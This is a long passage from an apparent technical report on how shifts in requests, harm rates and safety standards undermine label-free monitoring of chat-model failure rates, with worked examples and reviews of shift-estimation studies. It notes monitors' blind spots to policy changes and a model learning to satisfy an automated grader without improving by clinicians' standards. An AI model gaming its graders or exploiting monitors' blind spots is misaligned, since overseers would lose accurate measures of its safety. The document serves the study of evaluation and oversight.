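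In security work, the same response can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. An approved tester might need working attack code that would be dangerous to give to a stranger. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access for approved defenders, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for use in explicitly authorised engagements. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which users can ask to reproduce a vulnerability in an authorised test environment. Because approved users also have access to different models, a developer can't assume that the responses or safety verdicts from one group apply to the other.

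The standard for a safe response can also depend on location. The EU ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material includes a "without right" defence under national law, so it may apply differently across member states.

Importance weighting can correct for a change in who uses the model if the log records each user's age, access level and location. If the log contains only text, the change looks like concept shift.

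### Why the log gives no signal

In a pure concept shift, only the verdicts change. The consequences for a developer who relies on unlabelled traffic follow in four steps:

1. The mix of requests, P(x), and the model's behaviour, M(r|x), are the same as at assessment. Together they determine how common each pair of request and response is in the log, so the pairs also have the same distribution as before.
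2. A monitor calculates its statistics from these pairs. They might include the flag rate, the average confidence or the distance between old and new embeddings. If the pairs have the same distribution, so does any statistic that the monitor calculates from them in the same way.
3. A test raises an alarm when a statistic crosses a threshold. The chance of this is the same as if nothing had changed, so the test detects the shift no more often than it gives a false alarm.
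4. A label-free estimator combines the log with the old labels. Neither has changed, so the estimator gives the old failure rate, apart from sampling error.

The new verdicts don't appear anywhere in this argument, so it holds whether the guidance makes one answer unsafe or every answer unsafe.

In the running example, the true rate is 78.9 per 100,000, but importance weighting, the label shift correction and a doubly robust estimate all give 28.9. Importance weighting gives every request a weight of 1. The label shift correction gives a harmful share of 1%, because the flag rate is still 1.895%. The doubly robust estimate is the same because neither the predictor's output nor its errors on the old verdicts have changed. All three methods use the same outdated verdicts, so their agreement is not evidence that 28.9 is correct. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but would not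 correct it.

An alarm might still follow the change by coincidence. If a developer runs a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in the ten weeks after the new guidance is about 40%, the same as in the ten weeks before it.

The traffic may change along with the standard. News reports about the guidance might double the share of questions about doses from 0.5% to 1%, and a monitor could detect this. But importance weighting would still estimate an overall rate of 29, because it would apply the old, low failure rate to those questions. With twice as many dose questions and the same 10% of their answers now unsafe, the true rate would be 129.

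The argument above doesn't apply when the requests or responses also change. Users might reply that a pharmacist had contradicted the model, which would give the developer a clue if someone read those conversations. A model with web search might find the new guidance and correct its answers.

### Announced and unnoticed changes

The log may not show that the standard has changed, so the developer has to learn about it elsewhere. Laws are the easiest case because they usually come with a date. *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, reports that the EU published its regulation on 24 July 2026, four months before the ban on intimate imagery was due to apply. A provider could use those four months to regrade old responses.

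Tracking a law only at the start of the legislative process isn't enough. Cuatrecasas notes that the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, so a compliance team that prepared from the proposal would have missed it.

Developers also announce many changes to their own policies. OpenAI lists updates to its *Model Spec* in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* includes another from 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values and adjusted some of the model's default behaviour. That makes five announced updates in less than 14 months. OpenAI has put the source text in a public repository, where it said it planned to publish new versions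 regularly, so anyone can compare them line by line.

The published *Model Spec* is only part of the standard. It refers to non-public OpenAI policies, and graders may work from more detailed guides. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model could not see a change to those internal rules.

The published standard and the model's behaviour can also change at different times. OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-5 Instant with better responses to distress on 3 October 2025, but published the corresponding changes to the *Model Spec* on 27 October. A monitor that compared responses might have raised an alarm in early October, when the model was improving. It would have had nothing to detect on 27 October if only the document changed that day.

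Monitoring is much better at detecting that a model has gotten worse than that the standard for a safe response has changed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. If the company had instead tightened its policy without changing the model or the flagging system, the number of flags would not have increased.

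Hodge and colleagues recommend that operators of autonomous systems keep checking that a system meets its safety requirements while it is in use, and record any violations that would invalidate its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. Someone also has to check that the requirements themselves are still correct. For a chat model, that may mean keeping up with medical guidance on every subject that users ask about.

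### How far can the failure rate move?

Once the developer knows roughly which responses a new standard affects, there is a limit on how much the overall unsafe rate can change:

U_new − U_old = (share of traffic that changes from safe to unsafe) − (share that changes from unsafe to safe).

The failure rate can't change by more than the share of traffic whose verdict changed. In the running example, 50 responses per 100,000 become unsafe and none become safe, so the failure rate rises by the full 50 per 100,000.

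The developer doesn't know the figure of 50 without regrading, but may know that the guidance concerns only questions about doses. These make up 500 requests per 100,000, so with a starting rate of 28.9, the new rate is at most 529. This bound is far too loose to support a claim of "fewer than 50". The claim is certain to hold only if fewer than about 21 verdicts per 100,000 have changed.

The limit is more useful when a new rule concerns rare conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.03% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Suppose these shares also apply to the model in the running example. A new rule that affected only replies to possible psychosis or mania could add at most 10 unsafe responses per 100,000, even if every one of those replies was unsafe. The total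 would be no more than 39, so the claim would still hold. A rule about emotional attachment could add up to 30, for a total of 59, so the claim might fail.

These limits depend on OpenAI's estimates, which the company describes as initial and difficult to make. The limits would also be too low if the rule affected other conversations. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 rule covers delusions in users who show no distress, and some of these cases may not count as emergencies.

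The conditional unsafe rate can move much further, because harmful requests are only 1% of traffic. If a new policy reclassified 50 of every 100,000 responses from safe to unsafe, and all 50 were responses to harmful requests, the conditional rate would rise from 1.9% to 6.9%.

A failure rate can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose a revised policy reclassifies 20 of every 100,000 responses from unsafe to safe, and another 20 from safe to unsafe. The overall rate is still 28.9 per 100,000, but more than two thirds of the failures are now of a kind the old policy allowed. Anyone who relied on the old claim as evidence about a particular danger would need to check it again.

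### Can an AI judge regrade the old log?

A developer who knows about the new standard can give it to an AI judge and have the judge regrade old conversations. This can reveal a change that no label-free test could detect, even though the conversations are the same. The no-signal argument applies only when the developer analyses the log in the same way before and after the shift, and regrading changes the analysis by giving the judge information from the new policy. Without that information, the judge will keep applying the old standard.

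The judge's measured error rates no longer apply, however, because the new standard changes which responses are unsafe. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 1% of safe ones under the old standard. If the judge isn't updated to reflect the medical guidance, it will flag 90% of the 28.9 old failures but only 1% of the 50 new ones, so its true positive rate will fall from 90% to about 34%.

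Giving the judge the new guidance may not fully solve this. Suppose it regrades the 500 answers about doses but often accepts the old dose, because that dose was labeled acceptable in most of its training data. If it flags 30% of the 50 unsafe answers and 1% of the 450 safe ones, it flags 3.9% of the total.

If the developer corrects this result using the old true and false positive rates of 90% and 1%, the estimated share of unsafe answers is (3.9 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 3.3%. This adds about 16 unsafe responses per 100,000 to the original 29, for a total of 45, so the claim appears to hold. With the correct rates of 30% and 1%, the estimate is 10% and the total is 79. To learn that the true positive rate has fallen to 30%, the developer needs people to grade some of the answers under the new guidance.

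*SpecEval* (2025) automatically turns a developer's written specification into test cases and uses language models to judge the responses against it. It tested 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution for its models. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some rules, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice.

A developer could rerun such a test after revising its policy. But because rules differ, an average score is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new one. A low score may also reflect the judge's mistakes, as when OpenAI's grader penalised permitted translations. The *SpecEval* averages don't show how a judge's accuracy changes when the policy changes. A direct test would have people and the judge grade the same responses under the old and new policies, then compare the judge's error rates.

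OpenAI's October 2025 results allow a rough comparison between automated grading and grading by clinicians under new standards. The table shows the percentage reduction in responses that fell short. The automated column is calculated from the compliance scores that OpenAI published for the old and new versions of GPT-5. In mental health, for instance, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

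| Area | Automated grading | Clinicians | Estimate for real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% | 80% |

In the two areas that OpenAI was adding to its standard safety tests, the automated tests show much larger improvements than the clinicians found. For suicide and self-harm, the automated tests show only a slightly larger improvement. The results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. The gap may also arise because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. If a taxonomy omits something that clinicians care about, the model can learn to score well with the automated grader without improving as much by the clinicians' standards.

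Even a perfect judge can't regrade a response if the verdict depends on facts it doesn't have. The full text of the EU ban wouldn't show whether the person in a photograph had consented. A judge also couldn't reliably tell from the conversation alone whether a user was 16 or had permission to attack a particular computer system.

### Changed standards and inconsistent graders

When a second round of grading produces different verdicts, the standard may have changed, or the graders may disagree about how to apply it. In OpenAI's study, clinicians judging whether the same responses were desirable agreed with each other in 71–77% of cases. Regrading similar responses with different clinicians could therefore change about a quarter of the verdicts, even if the standard stayed the same.

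The direction of the changes helps to distinguish a changed standard from disagreement between graders, because disagreement alone produces roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Suppose each grader independently gives the wrong verdict 15% of the time. Two graders will then disagree on about 26% of responses. If different graders from the same pool regrade 1,000 responses under the same standard, about 130 verdicts will change from safe to unsafe and about 130 from unsafe to safe.

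Now suppose that all 1,000 responses are answers about doses, that almost all of them were safe under the old guidance, and that the new guidance makes 10% of them unsafe. About 187 verdicts will change from safe to unsafe, and only about 117 from unsafe to safe. The imbalance suggests that the second round was stricter.

A change in verdicts doesn't show what caused it. A new group of clinicians might be more cautious than the old one, and an automated grader might misread a rule in the same way every time, as OpenAI's did with translations. To rule this out, the developer can have the same graders apply both versions of the policy to the same responses, in random order. A consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts is then evidence that the policy change caused it.

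Regrading only the responses that the new standard might affect also helps. If graders are wrong 15% of the time and the new standard changes 50 verdicts per 100,000, disagreement across all responses would rise from 25.5% to only 25.52%, which no sample of practical size could detect. Among only the answers about doses, it would rise from 25.5% to about 30.4%.

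## How have the same methods fared when tested on more than one kind of shift?

Most label-free estimators rely on a single assumption about what has changed, so testing them only on shifts that fit that assumption overstates how well they would work in use. A fairer test runs the same methods on the same data under several kinds of shift. González and colleagues did this with product reviews under covariate, label and concept shift. Other studies cover two of the three.

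### Three shifts in one collection of reviews

The reviews came from a collection of 233 million written for Amazon. González and colleagues kept those about books and electronics that had at least 200 characters and that at least one user had found useful. In most of the tests, four or five stars made a review positive, one or two made it negative, and the researchers dropped reviews with three. In each run, they trained a simple classifier on 5,000 reviews, then had six methods estimate the share of positive reviews in test samples, usually of 500:

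- plain counting, which reports the share of reviews that the classifier labels positive
- adjusted counting, which is the flag-rate correction
- probability averaging, which averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels
- adjusted probability averaging, which applies the flag-rate correction to that average
- distribution matching, which blends the old scores of positive and negative reviews in whatever proportion best fits the new scores
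- the method of Saerens and colleagues, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to the estimated share.

The researchers created label shift by changing the proportion of positive reviews. They created covariate shift by changing the mix of book and electronics reviews, and sometimes also the proportion of positive reviews. They created concept shift by changing how many stars a review needed to count as positive.

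The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of these tests. Each range covers both directions of the shift, such as books to electronics and electronics to books.

| Method | Positive share moves by 50 points | Product category switches completely, positive share stays at 50% | Category mix moves by 50 points, positive share rises from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 16.6–16.7 | 7.0–10.7 | 7.3–9.3 |
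| Adjusted counting | 8.6–8.9 | 9.0–14.7 | 2.2–3.8 |
| Probability averaging | 16.0–16.2 | 5.5–6.5 | 10.8–11.3 |
| Adjusted probability averaging | 3.6–4.2 | 8.7–10.9 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Distribution matching | 2.8–3.0 | 14.2–15.5 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Saerens and colleagues | 2.4–2.9 | 11.5–20.0 | 2.2–3.1 |

### When the share of positive reviews changed

Under label shift, the methods designed for it did best. When the positive share moved by 50 points in one direction, plain counting was off by 16.6 points, adjusted counting by 8.6 and the method of Saerens and colleagues by 2.9. Plain counting did badly because it doesn't correct for the classifier's bias towards the class that was more common in training.

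The average for adjusted counting includes some very large errors, which came from training sets in which 2% or 98% of reviews were positive. These sets of 5,000 reviews contained only 100 examples of the rarer class, too few to measure the classifier's error rates easily. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was below 0.05, so the correction multiplied any error in the flag rate by more than 20. González and colleagues found that adjusted counting would have been about as accurate as distribution matching without these extreme cases.

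Safety data resemble these extreme cases more than the typical ones. In the running example, only 1% of requests are harmful, so a random sample of 5,000 labelled requests would contain about 50 harmful ones. A developer can partly avoid the problem by labelling extra harmful requests, because the correction requires accurate error rates for each class but not a representative mix.

### When the products changed

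The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the products and kept the positive share at 50%. After training on electronics and testing on books, the method of Saerens and colleagues was off by 20 points, compared with 6.5 for probability averaging. The switch to books changed the distribution of the classifier's scores, and the method counted this as a change in the positive share. Tasche had predicted from theory that probability averaging would do well here, because under covariate shift a review's probability of being positive stays the same. It was still off by several points because a classifier trained only on electronics gives unreliable probabilities for books.

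These results are for a complete switch. When the share of book reviews moved by only 20 percentage points, all six methods gave estimates within about 1 to 2 points of the truth.

Probability averaging lost its advantage once the positive share changed too. When the category mix changed by 50 points and the positive share rose from 50% to 75%, it was off by about 11 points, while the four methods that adjust for a new share were off by 2 to 4. When the category switched completely from electronics to books and the positive share rose to 75%, no method worked well, with errors of 19 to 24 points.

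These figures give some support for adjusting by default when a team doesn't know which shift it faces. Under a 50-point label shift, probability averaging was about 13 points less accurate than the best method. When the category mix moved by 50 points and the positive share stayed at 50%, the method of Saerens and colleagues was less than 2 points less accurate than the best. But the two 50-point changes aren't equivalent, since people praise and criticise books and electronics in many of the same words. A new way of disguising harmful requests might change the text much more than a change in product category does.

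González and colleagues also tested local covariate shift, in which one subgroup of a class grows or shrinks. They added or removed positive book reviews and left all other groups unchanged. Methods that adjust for a change in class proportions did worse than under ordinary label shift, because the positive reviews as a whole no longer resembled those in training.

Plain counting and probability averaging improved, but only by luck. Both tend to overestimate the positive share when positive reviews become rarer. Here, most of the positive book reviews were gone, so the remaining positives were mainly about electronics. The classifier had seen fewer of these in training and missed more of them, which lowered the estimates and offset part of the overestimation.

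### When the definition of "positive" changed

To test concept shift, the researchers used equal numbers of reviews with each star rating and chose one of four cutoffs between negative and positive. They trained the classifier with one cutoff and tested it with another, so the mix of reviews stayed the same but some had the opposite label.

All six methods got worse as the training and test cutoffs for a positive review moved further apart. González and colleagues published these results only as a plot, but we can estimate the expected errors from the design. If every review with two or more stars counts as positive in training, 80% are positive. If only five-star reviews count as positive in the test, the true share is 20%. A perfect method would still report 80%, because it has no information about the new definition. Each one-star gap between the cutoffs therefore adds about 20 points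 of error, however good the classifier is.

The study also shows how concept shift can make a poor method look good. In one experiment, half the training reviews and three quarters of the test reviews were positive. When the definition of a positive review stayed the same, probability averaging underestimated the rise by about 15 points, while the method of Saerens and colleagues was close to the truth. The researchers then changed the definition so that three-star reviews, which had been positive in training, were negative in the test. The classifier still treated them as positive, which pushed the estimate up and cancelled part of the original error. A team that compared methods on this test alone might choose probability averaging because of a success that wouldn't recur.

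### The same methods on the running example

The running example shows a similar pattern when harm is rare. The table gives the results of applying three of the methods to the developer's filter under four changes. In the last change, a new policy reclassifies 1% of traffic from benign to harmful, but the requests stay the same.

| Change | True harmful share | Plain counting | Probability averaging | Adjusted counting |
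|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised share of harmful requests rises to 40% (covariate shift) | 1% | 1.76% | 0.94% | 0.85% |
| Harmful requests triple (label shift) | 3% | 3.69% | 1.85% | 3.00% |
| 300 disguised requests per 100,000 replace benign ones (local covariate shift) | 1.3% | 2.04% | 1.07% | 1.16% |
| New policy reclassifies benign requests (concept shift) | 2% | 1.90% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

As with the reviews, adjusted counting is best under label shift and probability averaging under covariate shift. Both underestimate the harmful share under local covariate shift and miss the concept shift completely. Plain counting comes closest to the truth after the policy change, but only because its false alarms happen to be about as numerous as the requests that the new policy reclassified.

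### From class shares to failure rates

González and colleagues estimated how common a class is, whereas a safety claim usually concerns how often a model fails. But Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect method for estimating class shares could also be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy, and vice versa.

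To estimate the classifier's accuracy, the developer splits the new inputs by the classifier's output and estimates the class shares in each part. In the running example, where harmful requests have tripled, the filter flags 3,685 requests per 100,000. If the developer correctly estimates that 73.7% of these are harmful, the filter was right about 2,715 of them. If 0.3% of the 96,315 unflagged requests are harmful, the filter was right about another 96,030. Its accuracy is therefore 98.7%.

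The same procedure works for an AI judge's verdicts on responses. But any error in the estimated shares carries over to the estimated accuracy, so both are wrong when the share estimator fails under concept shift.

Moreo's experiments cover covariate and label shift, but not concept shift. For covariate shift, he fine-tuned three small language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to classify reviews from one of three websites. Half the reviews in each dataset are positive. He then built 100 test sets of 250 reviews, starting with reviews only from the training site and gradually replacing them with reviews from another, to measure how a method's error grows with the size of the shift. The models classify reviews and don't write responses.

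### A router with a 90% precision target

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that act only when they are confident. One is an intent router, which decides what a user of a virtual assistant is asking for. The assistant acts on the router's decision if the router's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. *Precision* is the share of the decisions acted on that are correct, and *coverage* is the share of all requests the system acts on.

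The researchers set a precision target of 90% and used labelled data to certify thresholds that met it. They then tested label shift and concept shift on CLINC150, a collection of requests sorted by intent, using five separately trained models with 30 repetitions for each.

For label shift, they increased the share of out-of-scope requests, which matched none of the intents the router could recognize, from 6.25% in the original evaluation data. At a 30% share, the old threshold's precision fell to 75.3%. The table compares two ways of reweighting the old labelled data to match the new share.

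| Method at 30% out-of-scope requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the exact ratios of new to old shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with ratios estimated by a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Reweighting with the exact ratios met the target of 90% precision, but the system then acted on fewer than half of all requests. Developers wouldn't normally know the exact ratios, so reweighting with estimated ratios is more realistic. That version acted on more requests but missed the target, so its higher coverage is little advantage to a developer who has promised 90% precision.

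To simulate concept shift, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged and turned some of the router's confident correct decisions into errors, as if the correct intent for those requests had changed. Reweighting had no effect because every weight was 1.

Recalibrating the threshold on new labels helped when the change was small. At a severity of 5%, it gave a precision of 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%, roughly half of what it had been. At a severity of 10%, the system couldn't certify any threshold in any repetition, so it abstained on every request. We'd expect this if about a tenth of even the most confident decisions are wrong, because raising the threshold then can't bring the error rate safely below 10%.

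More labels would help little so close to the target. In a separate calculation, Priye and colleagues considered a system with 50 categories, each needing its own guarantee of 90% precision. For an 80% chance of certification, each category needs 450 labelled examples if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

Abstaining on everything is a safe way for a certificate to fail, but the system then answers nothing. The equivalent for a chat model would be to withdraw the safety claim or send every request to a person. But the system abstained only because it had received new labels. Without them, it would have kept using the old threshold.

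### Small changes are hard to detect

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By then, the system would already have acted on many wrong decisions.

The medical guidance in the running example changes the verdicts on only 0.05% of responses, a share of traffic about 50 times smaller, so a monitor like this one would be very unlikely to detect the change. Leong's monitor raised alarms much sooner, but in those tests every new prompt came from the shifted group and the classifier's scores changed sharply.

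In an earlier study, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting shift in two collections of small images, each with ten classes, and found that the size of the shift matters a great deal. They changed the inputs by adding noise, rotating the images or altering them to fool a classifier. They changed the class shares by removing some or all of the images in one class.

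The best detector compared the class probabilities that a trained classifier gave to the old and new images. Lipton and colleagues had originally designed this approach for label shift, but it also worked well on many changes to the inputs. Averaged over all the simulated shifts, it detected 70% with 1,000 new images and 79% with 10,000. The results varied a lot between shifts:

| Shift | Detected with 1,000 images | Detected with 10,000 images |
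|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 87% | 100% |
| Light noise | 10% | 10% |
| Images removed from one class | 40% | 70% |
| Images removed from one class, half of all images moderately rotated, moved or enlarged | 100% | 100% |

The shifts in this experiment differed in size as well as kind, so the third row doesn't show that label shift is harder to detect than covariate shift. Removing a whole class changes only about a tenth of the data, while heavy noise makes an image look very different.

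Detecting a shift also gives little indication of whether it is harmful. In one test, the old and new data showed the same objects from different angles. The detector correctly flagged the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues used a second classifier to find the images most typical of the new data, then checked the original classifier's answers on those. This required labels, but 100 to 1,000 times fewer than labeling the full sample would.

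That shortcut wouldn't work for a pure concept shift. No inputs would be more typical of the new data than of the old, so the second classifier could only pick examples at random.

### What carries over to safety verdicts

The reversals in these results and the failures under concept shift should also occur on safety data, because they follow from the methods' assumptions. Those assumptions are the same whether the text is a product review or a request for a poison.

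The sizes of the errors are much less likely to carry over. In the covariate shift tests by González and colleagues, between 25% and 75% of reviews were positive, while harmful requests make up only 1% of traffic in the running example. With no shift, the best method in their label shift tests was off by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the entire harmful share. But that average covers positive shares from near zero to near 100%, and the error could be smaller when the true share is 1%, though we can't tell from these tests by how much.

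The intent router's precision target is also far looser than most safety claims. It allows up to 10,000 wrong decisions per 100,000 the system acts on, compared with a limit of 50 unsafe responses per 100,000 in the running example.

Deliberate evasion could also change the results, since people who review books have no reason to hide their opinions from a classifier. Rabanser and colleagues point out that inputs can change without changing a detector's summary of them. They speculate that this is very unlikely when nobody is trying to cause it, and they don't present their approach as a defence against attackers.

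Of the data in these studies, the closest to safety verdicts are the online comments that Priye and colleagues used to test a moderation system. They kept all the toxic comments and only a sample of the others, so 48.1% of the pool was toxic. The system could act on 97% of the comments it classified as toxic while meeting a 90% precision target, but the researchers left this dataset out of their shift tests. They also tested the language model Qwen2.5-14B on choosing software tools, again without shifting the data. Leong tested safety classifiers on shifted prompts, but the wording and the share of harmful prompts changed together.

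None of these four studies tests all three kinds of shift on labelled safety data. González and colleagues could easily test concept shift because every review came with a rating from one to five stars, so they could redefine "positive" by changing the cutoff. Safety data usually record only whether a response passed or failed under one policy. For an equivalent test, graders would need to judge the same responses under at least two policies, or record how serious each problem was so that researchers could change the cutoff later.

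## How can a team tell which kind of shift has happened, and how many labels does it take?

When a chat service launches in a new country, all three kinds of shift can happen at once. People there ask about different things, a different share of them may have harmful aims, and the model's responses must follow different rules. Suppose the developer in the running example labels a very large sample of traffic after such a launch and finds that 117 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe, up from 29. The claim of "fewer than 50" is now false, but the developer can't tell from this figure why the rate rose.

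The developer needs to know which kind of shift has happened because the remedies differ. If the new country sets lower maximum doses for some medicines, the model's answers about doses have to change. If more people are sending harmful requests, correcting the dose answers won't fix most of that problem.

### Separating two of the shifts without labels

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each assume that only one thing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. It lets the labels and a few features of the input change together in any way, as long as everything else stays the same once those are known:

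P_new(other features | shifted features, label) = P_old(other features | shifted features, label).

If no features shift, this is ordinary label shift.

Suppose 10% of requests were in the new country's language before the launch and 40% are afterwards. At assessment, 1% of requests in each language were harmful. The share is still 1% in the original language but is now 4% in the new country's language. The developer's filter has its usual error rates in the original language, but in the new country's language it catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 4% of benign ones.

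After the launch, the filter flags 6.24% of requests in the new country's language. The flag-rate correction for that language correctly gives a harmful share of (6.24 − 4) / (60 − 4) = 4%. Combining the two languages gives a harmful share of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2% of all traffic.

A developer who applied the correction to all traffic at once, ignoring language, would get 2.7%. One who assumed covariate shift, meaning that a flagged request in a given language is as likely to be harmful as before, would get only 1.1%.

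This calculation was easy because the developer knew that the shifted feature was language. SEES, a method from Chen and colleagues, can also search for the shifted features. It considers weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and chooses those that make the old data match the new unlabelled data most closely.

The answer is identifiable if the classes still differ in the remaining features. In the example, the filter has to flag harmful and benign requests at different rates within each language. When the developer doesn't know which features shifted, the condition must hold for every set of features that might have shifted. Chen and colleagues note that the condition can fail if more than half of the features may shift. It can also fail at exactly half, because the true set and another candidate set can then cover all the features, leaving none to tell the classes apart.

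One experiment tested SEES on records of COVID-19 tests. At first, 40% of both older and younger people tested positive. To simulate a more dangerous variant, the experiment raised the rate to 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones. A classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points, and SEES estimated a change of 16.7. Black box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

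This simulated shift matched SEES's assumption exactly. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, on real differences between US states (employment and income) and between years (insurance). SEES has separate versions for continuous and discrete features.

| Data | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label shift method | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
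| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report that SEES reduces error by up to 66%, but that is relative to the worse of the two older methods on the insurance data. Relative to the better one, the reduction is 19%, and the discrete version of SEES does slightly worse than the label shift method. Even an error of 1.7 points is 34 times the 0.05% limit in the running example's safety claim.

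SEES also can't detect the new country's rules if they change only the verdicts and not the features.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a simpler procedure, which aims to identify the type of shift rather than estimate its effect. The team first estimates how common each diagnosis is in the new images and adjusts the old data to match. If the old and new data then look the same, the team attributes the shift to the change in prevalence. If differences remain, the team concludes that the images themselves have changed, with or without a change in prevalence.

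The second conclusion is safer than the first. In the earlier example of the ambiguous poison question, this procedure would report label shift, even though the log fit covariate shift equally well.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives another example of how poorly shift detection tracks loss of accuracy, using a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. Changing the class shares barely affected accuracy, but the detector flagged a shift whenever the inputs moved substantially. Swapping the class labels destroyed accuracy, yet detection stayed at its no-shift level on every dataset but one. The researchers had sampled that dataset's test data by class, so swapping the labels slightly changed which inputs they drew, and the detector responded to that change.

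### Requests that have no old verdict

Some requests after the launch will be unlike anything the model received before, such as questions about the new country's benefits system. It isn't clear what concept shift would mean for these requests, because measuring it requires comparing the chance that a given input has some label before and after the launch. If the input never occurred before the launch, the earlier chance is zero cases divided by zero cases, which is undefined.

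*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) explains that a conditional probability can take any value on inputs that had no chance of occurring before the launch, because no old probability depends on it. The average change in P(Y|X) over the new traffic is therefore arbitrary too. If a fifth of the new requests are of an unseen kind and nearly all the answers to them are now safe, they could contribute anything from zero to about 20 percentage points to the measured change, depending on the value assumed for the old P(Y|X). This problem is called support mismatch, and more data from before the launch can't solve it.

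*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), a later version of the work, compares each new input with similar old ones. It pairs them using optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. That distance, with a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique, measures covariate shift. The average difference between the labels of paired inputs measures concept shift. When the old and new inputs have the same distribution and the adjustment is zero, this measure of concept shift agrees with the usual definition.

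The new measure is always defined, but it can indicate concept shift when no standard has changed. Suppose the closest old match for a new question about a child's dose is a question about an adult's dose. Under the same rules, the same answer might be dangerous for the child and fine for the adult, yet the measure would count that difference as concept shift. It also requires labels for both the old and new data.

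Language-model safety has an advantage here over most problems in this literature, because the old standard is often a written policy that graders can apply to requests nobody had sent when it was in force. They can't do this if the old policy doesn't cover the subject, because they would have to invent a rule.

### Dividing up a change with labels from both sides

With some labels from the new data, a team can estimate how much of a change in performance comes from the inputs and how much from P(Y|X). It can first test which distributions have changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues also propose separate tests. They warn that a test of inputs and labels together can't attribute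 a difference to concept shift unless the distribution of inputs has stayed the same, and in practice it has often changed. Their paper covers predictive clinical models and excludes language models.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the size of each contribution. They compare the old and new P(Y|X) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. For this they define a shared distribution, in which the share of input x is proportional to

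P_old(x) × P_new(x) / (P_old(x) + P_new(x)).

The change in the failure rate is then the sum of three steps:

1. Move from the old inputs to the shared ones, keeping the old labels.
2. Switch from the old labels to the new ones on the shared inputs.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the new ones, keeping the new labels.

In the running example, suppose the disguised share of harmful requests rises from 10% to 40%, and a stricter policy raises the failure rate on disguised requests from 10% to 15%. The unsafe rate among harmful requests then rises from 1.9% to 6.6%. In the shared distribution, about 18% of harmful requests are disguised. Moving from the old mix of requests to the shared distribution adds 0.7 percentage points, applying the stricter policy adds 0.9, and moving to the new mix adds 3.1. The policy therefore accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and the change in the mix accounts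 for the rest.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, but 61% accurate in Maryland. They attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. A chat developer could likewise find that a change in P(Y|X) comes from a variable missing from the logs, such as a user's age or location.

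The remedy was different when the inputs had changed. In another test, young people were overrepresented in the training data, and reweighting that data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained only young people, reweighting could not make up for the missing older people, so the researchers needed data from them.

The method needs inputs that the two datasets have in common. Cai and colleagues find them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then giving the most weight to those it can't confidently assign to either dataset. If the old and new inputs were in different languages, the classifier would separate them easily, and almost nothing would count as shared. Three of the four classifiers in Leong's tests also separated old prompts from new ones easily. A team could compare requests by topic instead, but the result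 would depend on which topics it chose.

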